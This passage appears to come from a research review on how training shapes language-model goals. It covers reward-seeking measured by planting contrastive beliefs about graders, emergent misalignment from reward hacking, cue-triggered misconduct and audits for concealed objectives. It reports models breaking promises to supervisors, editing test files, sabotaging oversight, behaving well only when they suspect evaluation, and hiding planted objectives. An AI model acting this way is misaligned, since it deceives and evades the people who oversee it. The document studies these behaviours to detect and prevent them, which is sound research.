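Brown and Young hope to eventually explain how training shapes the values of large AI models, which also learn in stages. Developers first train a language model to predict text, then usually train it further on examples of good answers, human preferences and tasks with checkable solutions. If early goals also persist and block later ones in these models, the final stage of training would be a poor guide to what a model pursues in unfamiliar situations. The maze experiments make this a reasonable hypothesis but cannot test it.

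One obstacle to applying this method to language models is that the mazes have a complete list of candidate goals. Every object combines one colour and one shape, and the method assumes that the values of the two add up. Nobody has a comparable list for a language model, whose candidate goals might include being helpful, sounding confident or pleasing the person who rates its answers. These are not separate features that an experimenter can recombine at will.

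The agents also started from random weights and used one type of image-processing network, which is known to favour shape over colour. A language model begins its later training with many concepts already learned from text, including descriptions of goals and of AI systems. Experiments with coloured shapes provide no evidence about which of these concepts training reinforces most easily.

Minimax regret faces a different difficulty, because someone must supply the correct reward in the rare situations that expose a wrong goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues argue that the method should work better as AI improves, since more capable systems will be better at finding or constructing those situations. But nobody can reliably supply the correct reward for the questions that concern Friedl and colleagues, which are too difficult for humans to evaluate, so an adversary that found such a question could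 not measure the model's regret.

The guarantee also covers only the situations that the adversary can produce. A maze agent receives the positions of walls, cheese and mouse, with no information about whether it is in training, but a language model may be able to detect this. If it behaves well whenever it detects a test and differently otherwise, its regret will be low in every situation the adversary produces. More varied training would not necessarily solve this, and might favour models that infer what the grader rewards in each new setting.

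## Language models: changing what the model believes about its grader

Moving the coin exposed the CoinRun agent's goal because its proxy was a place, which an experimenter can separate from the coin. A language model may learn to do whatever earns a good score, a proxy that is much harder to separate from the intended goal. During reinforcement learning, an automated grader, such as a set of tests run on the model's code, scores each output, and the score is the reward. A model that does what its developers want and a model that does what the grader rewards behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. An experimenter can't tell the two models apart by giving them new tasks if the graders for those tasks are also accurate.

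An experimenter therefore needs a conflict between the grader and the developers. The obvious way to create one is to describe it in the prompt, and this sometimes works. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) asked a version of OpenAI's o3 model for a random odd number and included a stray block of data showing that a grader rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4.

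However, capable models often suspect they are being tested. In one transcript, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. In another, the model decided the stated grader preference was a trap and followed OpenAI's leadership instead. Both choices look loyal, but a model that cares only about its score could also make them.

OpenAI's alignment researchers acknowledge that suspicion of this kind already weakens ordinary safety tests. Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming*, an overview of the organisation's work on deceptive AI, reports that GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in only 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But in 41–51% of samples, Astra mentioned that it might be under evaluation. Because of this, and because it had only three days for testing, Apollo concluded that the low rate was not substantial evidence for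 or against Astra's alignment.

Researchers also cannot rely only on the reasoning that a model writes before it answers to detect reward-seeking. On tests designed to elicit this behaviour, two versions of o3 reasoned about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%, so some of those actions came without any written reasoning about a grader.

### Reward-seeking as sensitivity to beliefs

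Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI count a model as seeking reward insofar as it has a concept of its grader and acts on its beliefs about what that grader will score highly. They measure this as the causal sensitivity of the model's behaviour to those beliefs, meaning how much its behaviour changes when an experimenter changes only the beliefs.

High reward alone does not make a model reward-seeking. A model might write good code from habit, without thinking about a grader, in which case changing its beliefs about graders would not change its code. The definition also allows a model to be reward-seeking to different degrees and in some settings more than others. For example, a model might rely on rules of thumb about pleasing users in ordinary conversation, but think about graders in programming tasks that resemble its training.

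"Grader" here includes the source of reward in training, the program that scores an evaluation, and the monitor that watches a deployed model.

The definition covers two motives for seeking reward. A model might value the grader's approval for its own sake (terminal reward-seeking), or it might use approval to protect some other goal, for instance by avoiding modification (instrumental reward-seeking). Deceptive alignment, as Hubinger and colleagues described it in 2019, is an extreme case of the instrumental kind. Both motives produce the same behaviour while a grader is present. The behaviour may differ once graders lose their power over the model, because an instrumental reward-seeker then has no reason to keep satisfying them.

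### Planting two opposite beliefs

To change a model's beliefs without putting anything suspicious in the prompt, Højmark and colleagues used synthetic document finetuning. This method continues the model's training on invented articles, memos and textbooks, all written as though some claim were true. The model absorbs the claim in much the same way as it absorbed facts from its original training text. Their procedure has four steps:

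1. Write a description of a world in which the claim is true, with supporting background.
2. Have a language model extract individual facts from the description.
3. Have the same model expand these facts into about 4,600 documents of many kinds, roughly 10 million tokens in total (a token is a word or part of a word).
4. Train the model under study to predict the text of these documents.

The documents describe what somebody prefers but never show an AI system acting on that preference. If they did, the model might simply imitate the behaviour, which would reveal nothing about its motives.

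Most of the invented preferences concern three choices of Python coding style. A programmer can build a list with a list comprehension, which is a compact expression, or with a longer loop. Text can go in single or double quotation marks. Code can catch errors and carry on, or stop when one occurs. No option is correct in general, and the choices come up in many tasks, so an experimenter can count how often a model picks each option.

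In early trials, the researchers planted a belief about only one party's preference, which gave misleading results. They trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents in which European Union law required list comprehensions. The model concluded that the leadership must endorse EU law, and wrote comprehensions. Højmark and colleagues call this belief transfer. It would also affect a test of reward-seeking, because a model that learns that graders reward comprehensions may infer that users like them too, and write them to please users.

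The solution is to teach each copy of the model that the grader and users have opposite preferences. One copy learns that the grader rewards comprehensions while users prefer loops, and another learns the reverse. If the first copy writes comprehensions, it cannot be doing so to please users, because it has learned that they prefer loops.

Each experiment sets the grader against one of three authorities: the community of people who program with language models, OpenAI's leadership, or EU law. The researchers included EU law as a control because they expected it to have the least influence on a model writing code. They used equal amounts of similar documents about both sides, so that a model would not favour one side only because it had seen more about it.

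Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the work, express the result as a grader gap:

$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

$f$ is a behaviour, such as writing comprehensions, $\neg f$ is its opposite, $G$ is the grader and $D$ is the opposing authority. The first term is how often the model shows $f$ after learning that the grader favours $f$ and the opponent favours $\neg f$. The second is how often it shows $f$ after learning the reverse. The gap is 100 percentage points for a model that always follows the grader, −100 for one that always follows the opponent, and zero for one that ignores both.

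### Breaking a promise

Preferences about quotation marks are harmless, so Højmark and colleagues also applied the method to honesty. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and an OpenAI leadership that insists on honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. They then gave the model a programming task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish.

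They compared two checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training. Both came from a long reinforcement learning run that OpenAI used to improve o3's capabilities, before any safety training. The percentages show how often each checkpoint broke its promise:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Grader gap |
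|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 40 − 24 = 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 87 − 9 = 78 points |

The gap was almost five times as large late in training. In the 9% condition, following the grader meant being honest, and the late checkpoint was usually honest, even though it had learned that the leadership wanted the task finished. Its honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded.

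Sometimes the model stated the choice in its written reasoning. In one transcript, which the researchers chose as a striking case, the late checkpoint recalled the leadership's policy on lying. It then reasoned that the grader runs tests and would fail an honest refusal. It decided to make the promise and use the tool anyway, and called this "explicit deception: a broken promise with the supervisor."

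The gap between the two copies' rates is more informative than either rate alone, because the documents also changed the models' behaviour in other ways, and any effect common to both copies largely cancels out. Both sets of documents made the early checkpoint break its promise much less often than before. Højmark and colleagues suspect that so much text about honesty made honesty more salient, regardless of who was said to want it. The late checkpoint had broken its promise nearly as often before the finetuning as it did in the 87% condition, so learning that the grader rewards completion changed little, perhaps because the model already assumed this.

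The promise test also resembles the situations in the documents, so the late checkpoint may have learned an unusually direct lesson. A second test, in which the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies a regulatory report, offers some reassurance. The gap was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

### Code style over a training run

The broader evidence comes from the three style choices. Højmark and colleagues took four checkpoints from the o3 run and tested every pair of the four authorities, including pairs without the grader. They finetuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of six pairs, three style choices and two opposite sets of beliefs, for a total of 144.

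The researchers tested the copies on 14 sets of programming tasks. Four of these were short Python problems, practical programming exercises, tasks with an ethical dilemma, and the promise test. The other ten placed the model in situations such as deciding whether to disable a monitoring system. For this analysis they looked only at the style of the code, not at what the model decided.

They report these results in log-odds, because a simple difference in rates can hide large effects. If a model already writes comprehensions 90% of the time, its rate can rise by at most 10 points. The log-odds gap is

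$$\Delta_f = \ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \ln\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two rates in the grader gap. The promise test shows how the scale works. For the late checkpoint, the odds of breaking the promise were 0.87/0.13, or about 6.7, under one set of beliefs and 0.09/0.91, or about 0.1, under the other. The beliefs changed the odds by a factor of about 68, which is a log-odds gap of 4.2. For the early checkpoint the factor was only 2.1, a gap of 0.75.

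The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over the 14 sets of tasks, grew from the early to the late checkpoints, whether the grader was set against users, the leadership or EU law. The gaps in comparisons without the grader stayed near zero and changed comparatively little, so the model had not become more responsive to authorities in general.

The rise could instead have come from later checkpoints recalling the documents better. The flat results for the other pairs don't rule this out, because a model that had always favoured the grader, and had always been indifferent between users and EU law, would show the same pattern as its recall improved. Højmark and colleagues examined this and several other explanations separately, including the longer reasoning of later checkpoints, and concluded that none adequately accounts for the rise.

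The rise was clear on the short Python problems and the promise test, with at least a 99% probability of a real increase against each of the grader's opponents. It was smaller on the ethical dilemmas and the practical exercises, and against some opponents it was uncertain or slightly negative. The researchers do not know why. The models may think less about graders on those tasks, or recall the documents less often.

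The calculated probability that the overall average increased is 1.000 against every opponent. That figure reflects how many outputs the researchers sampled. It does not account for variation between training runs, and all four checkpoints come from a single run of one model. It also does not apply directly to the o3 model OpenAI released, which had gone through safety training as well.

### Checking the method on models with known motives

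Nobody knows the true motives of an o3 checkpoint, so the researchers also needed models whose motives they knew. They trained three model organisms from gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model, each to please a different authority: users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership.

To make each model organism, the researchers instructed gpt-oss-120b to act for the chosen authority in an office-like setting full of documents with conflicting preferences. They kept the runs in which it did so, rewrote its reasoning so that pleasing the authority appeared to be its own aim instead of an instruction, and trained the model on the edited runs.

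On the short Python problems, the method identified the right authority for all three organisms. In the contest between grader and users over comprehensions, for example, the organism trained to please the grader had a grader gap of 81 points. On the other three sets of tasks, the method still worked for the organisms trained to please the grader and the leadership, but it gave the wrong answer for the organism trained to please users, which sided slightly with the grader on average.

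Højmark and colleagues blame the user-pleasing organism rather than the method. Unmodified gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader, and other checks showed that this organism had learned its role least well. They also found that the training had moved its gaps towards users, as intended. Their explanation is plausible, but a method biased towards the grader would produce the same pattern. For instance, the documents about the grader might be more convincing than those about users. Such a bias would affect every model given the same documents, so comparisons between models or checkpoints are safer than claims about how strongly any one model favours the grader.

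This comparison provides the best check on the method because the researchers did not make the models themselves. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained gpt-oss-120b and another open model, Kimi K2.5, on programming tasks that rewarded any solution that passed the tests. Both models learned to cheat by editing the test files. This is reward hacking, a particular way of getting reward that a model can learn without reasoning about its grader. For example, a model could learn only the narrow habit of skipping difficult tests.

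If these models had learned something broader than a few tricks, their grader gaps should have grown, and they did. The table gives the gap for comprehensions on the short Python problems, averaged over the grader's three opponents:

| Model | Before reward-hacking training | After |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The documents never mentioned editing test files, so the models could not have been repeating a trick they had practised. Redwood had also reported that gpt-oss-120b was faster to learn reward-seeking than Kimi K2.5 and reasoned about it more openly, which fits the difference in the table. The comparison is rough, though, because Højmark and colleagues used the same documents about OpenAI for both models. Kimi K2.5 was made by another company, so there is no particular reason to expect the wishes of OpenAI's leadership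 to influence it. Other experiments have examined whether training on reward hacking leads to other kinds of misconduct.

### A replication that found no effect

vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the o3 result on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after its reinforcement learning. The effect did not replicate. Anyone can inspect this experiment, because vigji released the code, the documents and all the outputs, whereas outsiders cannot examine the o3 checkpoints.

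The simplest explanation is that Olmo's training did not make it a reward-seeker. Training runs differ in length, tasks and graders, and Højmark and colleagues' results do not imply that every run has this effect. But the method may also have missed a real change. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before they got reliable results. Even then, models that could answer direct questions about the planted preferences often failed to recall them in the middle of a task. The researchers acknowledge that finding no gap in a new model could mean either that the model does not seek reward or that the setup is poor.

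A positive result is therefore easier to interpret than a negative one. Negative results could become harder to interpret as models improve, because a more capable model might recognise the beliefs as implanted and hide the preferences the test is meant to reveal. The researchers searched their transcripts and found no clear case of a model doubting the planted claims.

The method also ranks only the authorities that an experimenter thinks to include. A model might side with the grader against users but still defer to something else, such as OpenAI's published specification for its models' behaviour. Most of the tasks were short and simple, unlike the long research projects in which reward-seeking would matter most.

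### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

If reward-seeking did grow during o3's training, something must have favoured it over the other ways of earning the same reward. The 2026 post *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to study when this should happen, and hypothesises that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

*Puria's Shortform* (Puria, 2026) summarises the model, in which an AI system may act on any of several motivations in each kind of task, each leading to behaviour with some expected reward. When a behaviour earns a high reward, the system gets better at it and becomes more likely to act on the motivation behind it, at the expense of the others. Both changes carry over to other tasks, especially similar ones.

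In the toy model, enough diversity can make reward-seeking dominate by the end of training even if it is very rare at the start. On a log-log plot of diversity against the initial probability of reward-seeking, the boundary between runs where reward-seeking comes to dominate and runs where it doesn't is roughly a straight line. Each tenfold drop in the initial probability therefore requires multiplying diversity by roughly the same factor each time.

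A simpler calculation than a full simulation, and separate from the post's own equations, shows how such a line can arise. Suppose that training covers $D$ environments, which come up equally often. In each one, the model can succeed through a habit that works only there, or by working out what the grader rewards. Either approach earns a reward of 1, and anything else earns 0. Let $h$ be the probability that the model uses the local habit in a given environment, and $s$ the probability that it seeks reward, which is the same in all of them. While both are small, a standard policy-gradient method changes them at the rates

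$$\frac{dh}{dt} = \frac{h^2}{D}, \qquad \frac{ds}{dt} = s^2$$

where $t$ is the amount of training, in suitable units. The rates depend on the square of the probability because a common strategy has two advantages: the model tries it more often, and each success raises its probability by more. The $D$ appears because the model can practise a local habit only in its own environment, while every environment gives it practice at seeking reward.

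With starting values $h_0$ and $s_0$, the solutions stay low for a long time and then shoot up, at about $t = D/h_0$ for the habits and $t = 1/s_0$ for reward-seeking. The strategy that takes off first soon earns almost all the available reward and leaves the other little room to grow. Reward-seeking wins if

$$D > \frac{h_0}{s_0}$$

Suppose the model starts by using the right habit 1% of the time and seeking reward 0.01% of the time. The boundary is then at 100 environments:

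| Environments | Habits take off at | Reward-seeking takes off at | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $t$ = 1,000 | $t$ = 10,000 | Habits |
| 1,000 | $t$ = 100,000 | $t$ = 10,000 | Reward-seeking |

If reward-seeking were ten times rarer at the start, the boundary would move to 1,000 environments. Plotted on logarithmic scales, the boundary against the initial frequency of reward-seeking is a straight line with a slope of −1.

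This calculation unrealistically assumes that habits do not carry over at all and that reward-seeking carries over perfectly. Many useful skills are general too, and a commenter on *Physics of RL* pointed out that arithmetic probably generalises well without being a form of reward-seeking. A more serious complication is that doing what the developers want is also a general strategy. It would follow the same equation as reward-seeking, without the $D$. Diversity would favour both strategies over local habits, but not one over the other.

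In the calculation, which behaviour becomes common first depends on the starting probabilities. If the model begins by following the developers' intentions 1% of the time and seeking reward 0.1% of the time, reward-seeking would have to earn ten times as much reward to become common first. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, a post from the research group Geodesic, examines this dependence on the starting point, which it describes as "rich-get-richer" dynamics. Geodesic studies how earlier training affects the tendencies a model has when reinforcement learning begins.

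A head start may not last, however, because a reward-seeker earns slightly more reward than a model that does what its developers want where the grader makes mistakes. In a long enough training run, even a small advantage favours the reward-seeker. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward-seeking is one of a family of motivations that training could favour equally strongly.

In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, December 2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood introduce Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for studying such pressures in real training runs. It describes quantitatively which training pressures make a trait more or less common, so researchers can test claims that had rested mostly on verbal argument. The team checked the framework on several training setups and models.

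The o3 results are compatible with the hypothesis that varied training favours reward-seeking, but they do not test it. Højmark and colleagues compared earlier and later points in one run, not runs that differed in how varied their tasks were.

### How variety can both cure and cause the problem

In the game experiments, more varied training remedied goal misgeneralisation. The hypothesis in *Physics of RL* seems to contradict this, but the proxy goals in the two cases differ in one important way.

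Training on levels where the coin is somewhere other than the far right end pushes against the habit "run to the right". No task can push against the proxy "do what the grader rewards" in this way if the model judges the grader correctly, because the grader's score is the reward. Adding tasks will therefore not expose this proxy, and neither will an adversary that selects tasks by regret, since a well-informed reward-seeker has zero regret.

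Both claims can therefore be true. Varied training removes proxies that work only in certain situations, but it leaves strategies that work everywhere, including reward-seeking and doing what the developers want. These two strategies lead to different behaviour on tasks with a faulty grader, but there reward-seeking earns more reward.

The planted beliefs distinguish reward-seekers during a test, and developers might hope to use them in training too. They could plant a conflict between the grader and the leadership, then reward the model for siding with the leadership. But a reward-seeker could learn that its real grader now rewards loyalty to the leadership. It would then behave better in those tasks with its motive unchanged. Højmark and colleagues raise the concern that alignment training in general may teach a model what earns reward in particular settings without changing what it is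 trying to do.

Another approach is to make the intended motive earn just as much reward. Redwood Research suggests that inoculation prompting can help. Developers tell the model during training that exploiting the grader is acceptable, so a model that does so is still following instructions. Højmark and colleagues regard the technique as a partial remedy, because models trained this way can still generalise badly.

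## Language models: what carries over from training to new tasks

The planted-belief experiments tested for a motive by changing what a model believed about its grader. Other researchers train a model on one kind of task and measure how it behaves on different ones. If a model that has learned to cheat on programming tasks also misbehaves in conversation, what carried over could be a goal, a change of character or a set of habits.

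These possibilities would lead to different behaviour. A model that has learned a goal, such as getting a high score by any means, should misbehave wherever that raises its score and have no reason to do so elsewhere. A model whose general character has changed in training should behave worse in many ways, even when it gains nothing. A model that has only picked up habits should misbehave mainly in situations that resemble its training. Only a learned goal would meet the criteria for goal misgeneralisation.

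### Cheating on programming tasks

Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, and it began giving harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. This effect is known as emergent misalignment. The researchers first reported the experiment in 2025 and describe it in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026).

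In that experiment the researchers supplied the bad examples. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) tested whether the same thing could happen when a model learns to misbehave through reinforcement learning. They told a pretrained Anthropic model about several ways to cheat on programming tests, either through synthetic documents or in the prompt. They then trained it on real programming tasks from Anthropic's training, where these tricks worked.

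The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point in training it began to misbehave on unrelated tests, such as by cooperating with malicious users and trying to undermine safety research. When the researchers asked it to help write a program for detecting reward hacking, it tried to weaken the program in 12% of runs. About half of its responses to questions about its goals included reasoning on how to appear aligned while hiding other aims.

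The cheating itself was specification gaming, because the reward was faulty. The wider misconduct is harder to classify. A model whose goal is high scores would benefit from weakening a program that detects cheating. It gains nothing obvious from having malicious aims in a conversation about its goals, so those aims fit a change in the model's character better.

The effect of inoculation prompting also suggests that models learn more than habits. When the training prompt permitted cheating, the model still learned to cheat, but much less of the misconduct carried over to other tasks. If the model had only learned habits, the prompt's wording should have made little difference. What carried over apparently depended on what the cheating implied about the kind of assistant that would do it. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), an OpenAI study, found that a version of o3-mini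 trained to reward hack was more likely to sabotage oversight.

However, a single change of character does not explain what happened when MacDiarmid and colleagues tried to repair the model. After ordinary safety training, which used human preferences and chat-style prompts, the model behaved well on chat-like tests but still misbehaved on agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools over many steps. More varied safety training worked better.

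The wider misconduct has also been hard to reproduce in open models. In one set of replications, the models reliably learned to cheat, but the other misconduct varied between runs and appeared mostly on two of the tests. After reward-hacking training, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 had larger grader gaps but showed almost no new misconduct on tests without a score to win. Both models can, however, become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on bad examples.

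On unfamiliar tasks, those two models often tried the first trick they came up with and then stopped, even when exploring would have revealed a better one. They seem to have learned a set of tricks and a weak drive to use them, rather than the general drive to seek reward that their behaviour first suggested. Nobody knows which difference in models or training explains the contrast with Anthropic's result. It would help to give Anthropic's model opposite beliefs about whether its grader punishes misconduct, because misconduct that serves a high score should fall when the model believes it will be punished.

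### Shortcuts that ordinary scores miss

Limited transfer also appears in *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. The researchers built four environments, each with a loophole, and trained language models in them without telling the models to exploit it. The models often learned to do so:

- In one environment they followed the rules only in situations that looked like tests.
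- In another, where they judged their own answers, they overstated how often they were correct.
- Where an automatic measure scored their writing, they copied text to raise the score.
- Where the score itself was exposed, they altered it.

In some cases the models' ordinary task performance stayed the same or improved while the shortcut became more common, so a developer who monitored only performance would have had no warning.

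The shortcuts carried over to other tasks in what the study calls "structured but limited ways". They also spread to a student model when the researchers fine-tuned it on a capable teacher's outputs. In several cases, shortcuts learned through reinforcement learning were harder to remove than those copied from a teacher.

A capable model with a general drive to maximise reward should exploit all four loopholes, so limited transfer counts against such a drive. It doesn't rule out a narrower goal. A useful further test would be to close a loophole without changing how the situation looks, and make clear to the model that the shortcut no longer earns reward. A model pursuing reward should then stop using the shortcut, while one acting from habit would probably continue, at least for a while.

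### Misconduct that appears only on cue

A model can also pass standard tests because the tests do not resemble the situations in which it misbehaves. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) examined three ways of preventing emergent misalignment: mixing good examples in with the bad ones, fine-tuning on good examples afterwards, and inoculation prompting.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a mixture of insecure code and helpful, harmless conversations, and asked the models eight open questions unrelated to programming. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, and GPT-4.1 no more than 2.1%. The researchers then asked the same questions with an instruction to format the answer as Python code. With only 20% insecure code, the rates rose to 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2%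 for GPT-4.1.

The cue does not have to involve programming. Another model learned from harmful recipes for fish dishes and safe recipes for everything else. It gave a misaligned answer to a remark about being bored on a fishing trip 8.7% of the time, but never to the same remark about a road trip.

Fine-tuning on 10,000 good conversations did not reliably remove misbehaviour learned from insecure code. The models could pass the standard test and still misbehave when the prompt contained a coding cue. After inoculation prompting, prompts that resembled the inoculation prompt could trigger misbehaviour, even if they had the opposite meaning. The effect was weaker when the models trained on their own outputs or on examples that included reasoning. Both conditions are closer to Anthropic's reinforcement learning, so the results may overstate the risk there.

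The bundle-of-habits explanation accounts for the cues but not for the misconduct they trigger, which was more extreme than anything in the training examples. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that models learn "conditional personas", characters they adopt only in certain contexts.

This may also explain why Anthropic's safety training worked on chat-like tests, which resemble that training, but not on agentic ones, which resemble the programming tasks on which the model learned to cheat. Researchers could separate the effect of coding cues from the effect of acting as an agent by adding the cues to simple chat questions and comparing the results with those from agentic tasks that involve no programming.

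### One bad character or several

If narrow training strengthened a single bad character, different kinds of bad training should produce much the same pattern of misconduct. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested this with a benchmark called EMERGE. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets and measured eight behaviours, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination. For each dataset, they left out test questions on the same subject as the training.

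Some behaviours were common before fine-tuning, which left little room for an increase. The researchers therefore express each change as a share of the room available:

$$\Delta_b = \frac{r_b(M') - r_b(M)}{1 - r_b(M)}$$

Here $r_b(M)$ is how often the original model $M$ shows behaviour $b$, and $r_b(M')$ is how often the fine-tuned model $M'$ does. A rise from 60% to 80% gives 0.5, because the 20-point increase is half of the 40 points between 60% and 100%.

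They compared these profiles with the usual single score, the share of misaligned answers to eight standard questions. The score was a good guide to the overall size of the change (a rank correlation of 0.84) but a poorer one to which behaviours changed. For each pair of fine-tuned models with identical scores, they measured the largest difference on any one behaviour. The median was 0.28, compared with 0.07 from sampling noise alone. Fine-tuning on insecure code left the average standard score at zero but raised discrimination by 0.18.

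Training seems to change something broad, since so many behaviours outside the training subject change together. But a single "bad character" setting would not produce such different profiles. Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once on each dataset, so some of the differences may be due to chance. Repeating the runs would show whether a dataset reliably produces its own profile. Some of the apparent misconduct may also be incompetence, since Ministral-3-14B, the model that changed most, lost 6.67 percentage points on tests of ability.

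### Training good behaviour

In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) tested whether rewarding good behaviour in some situations would improve it in others.

They listed 15 beneficial traits, such as truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm. A language model then wrote realistic conversations that would test each trait in 12 domains, including health, law and engineering. Each conversation came with criteria for a good response. In one conversation, a user wants a risky update to a fleet of warehouse robots before a VIP visit, and a good response proposes a small, reversible trial.

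These conversations made up 5% of the reinforcement learning data, and ordinary training data made up the rest. The baseline model started from the same point and used the same amount of computing power, but trained only on ordinary data. Several control runs changed what went into the 5%:

| What filled the 5% | Tested on | Result against the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations from all domains, rewarded for the traits | 53 independent evaluations | Better on 44, by 9.1 points on average across all 53 |
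| Health conversations only, rewarded for the traits | 19 evaluations unrelated to health | Better on 17, by 11.3 points on average across all 19 |
| All domains except health and science, rewarded for the traits | 10 health and mental-health evaluations | Similar gains to the model trained on all domains |
| Conversations from all domains, rewarded for general helpfulness | 10 representative evaluations | No significant improvement on any |

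The run in the last row is the most informative control because it used the same conversations with a different reward, so the gains came from what the training rewarded and not from the topics. The health-only run is the best evidence of transfer. On programming tasks that a model can pass only by cheating, its score for good behaviour rose from 0.136 to 0.400, although none of the added conversations involved programming. But its gain of 3.7 points on the standard test for emergent misalignment could easily have been chance.

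Refusals explain only part of the improvement. The model trained on all domains refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the baseline. But when Jagadeesh and colleagues compared only cases where neither model refused, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations.

The model might also have learned to recognise tests and behave well in them. To check, the researchers looked separately at 16 evaluations based on real user traffic. The model improved on 14 of them, but the average gain was only 3.6 points. The overall average was 9.1, so the average gain on the other 37 evaluations must have been about 11.5 points. Real traffic may have left less room for improvement, but we would also expect this gap if some of the gain came from recognising tests.

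The training also made the model harder to misalign through later fine-tuning. When the researchers fine-tuned it to give bad medical advice, its score on a non-health test of misalignment fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for a model without reinforcement learning. The protection may have come from the beneficial traits, but this comparison cannot rule out that any reinforcement learning would have had the same effect.

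These results suggest a broad change in the model's behaviour, and the change was in the intended direction, so this isn't goal misgeneralisation. It is unclear how unified the change is. Across OpenAI's existing models, results on one alignment evaluation only weakly predict results on another, with an average rank correlation of 0.107. The largest common factor explains 28.2% of the variation, more than the 15–21% expected by chance.

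A model that seeks reward could produce the same gains if it had learned that graders often reward honesty. Researchers could also test this by planting the beliefs that the model's grader rewards cheating and that users want honesty. If the model stayed honest, reward-seeking could not explain the improvement.

### Planting an objective and looking for it

In all these studies, researchers have to infer what the model learned. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) knew the model's objective because they had trained it in deliberately. They trained the model to exploit the biases of reward models, which learn to predict human ratings and are then used to grade outputs in training. They also trained it to conceal this objective.

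Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the procedure on an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, with some changes. It had three stages:

1. The model trained on synthetic documents describing 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as liking chocolate in recipes, unnecessary decimal places and film recommendations.
2. It then trained on pairs of answers, learning to prefer the ones that exploited more of these biases. The researchers removed every example that involved five of the biases.
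3. Finally, it learned to deny or avoid mentioning its objective under questioning.

After the second stage, the model also exploited the five held-out biases more often. A habit of adding chocolate to recipes would not by itself lead a model to exploit a different bias, but the documents described both as things that reward models rate highly. This is good evidence that the model had learned something more general than the individual behaviours. A model fine-tuned only on examples of high-scoring answers did not generalise to the held-out biases. The same kind of behaviour can therefore come from a general objective or from habits, depending on how the model learned it.

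Sheshadri and colleagues also found an internal feature that was active when the model exploited several different biases and when it read the documents about them. The feature also responds to chemistry and technology, and the researchers did not test whether it caused the behaviour. A stronger behavioural test would be to tell the model that reward models' preferences have changed. A model trying to satisfy those preferences should stop adding chocolate, while one with a fixed habit would continue.

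In the original experiment, four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it. The fourth could query the model but had no access to its weights or training data. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an AI agent that later attempted the same audit. It succeeded in 13% of attempts, or 42% when the researchers pooled the findings of many agents. Tools for examining the network and searching the training data were key to success. The researchers had developed the agent on this audit, so it may do worse on others.

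Success also depends heavily on how the researchers planted the objective. Two indirect methods exposed relevant information in the original model. Asking the model to write the user's next message worked in 1.2% of samples, and having it continue a third-person description of the assistant worked in 11.4%. Neither method worked on the replication once it had learned to conceal its objective.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measured this dependence across 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. An AI investigator did best on models that had learned the behaviour from documents and had weaker training in concealment, identifying it in 51.3% of attempts, averaged over the tools it used. It succeeded in 22.2% of attempts on models that had learned from demonstrations and had stronger concealment training. Tools that read or changed the network's activations helped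 somewhat with the first group, but on average made the investigator less successful on models with stronger concealment training.

Planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones, because narrow fine-tuning changes a small, recognisable part of what a network represents. An auditor looking for a planted behaviour also has a definite answer to find, whereas a naturally trained model may have no single hidden objective.

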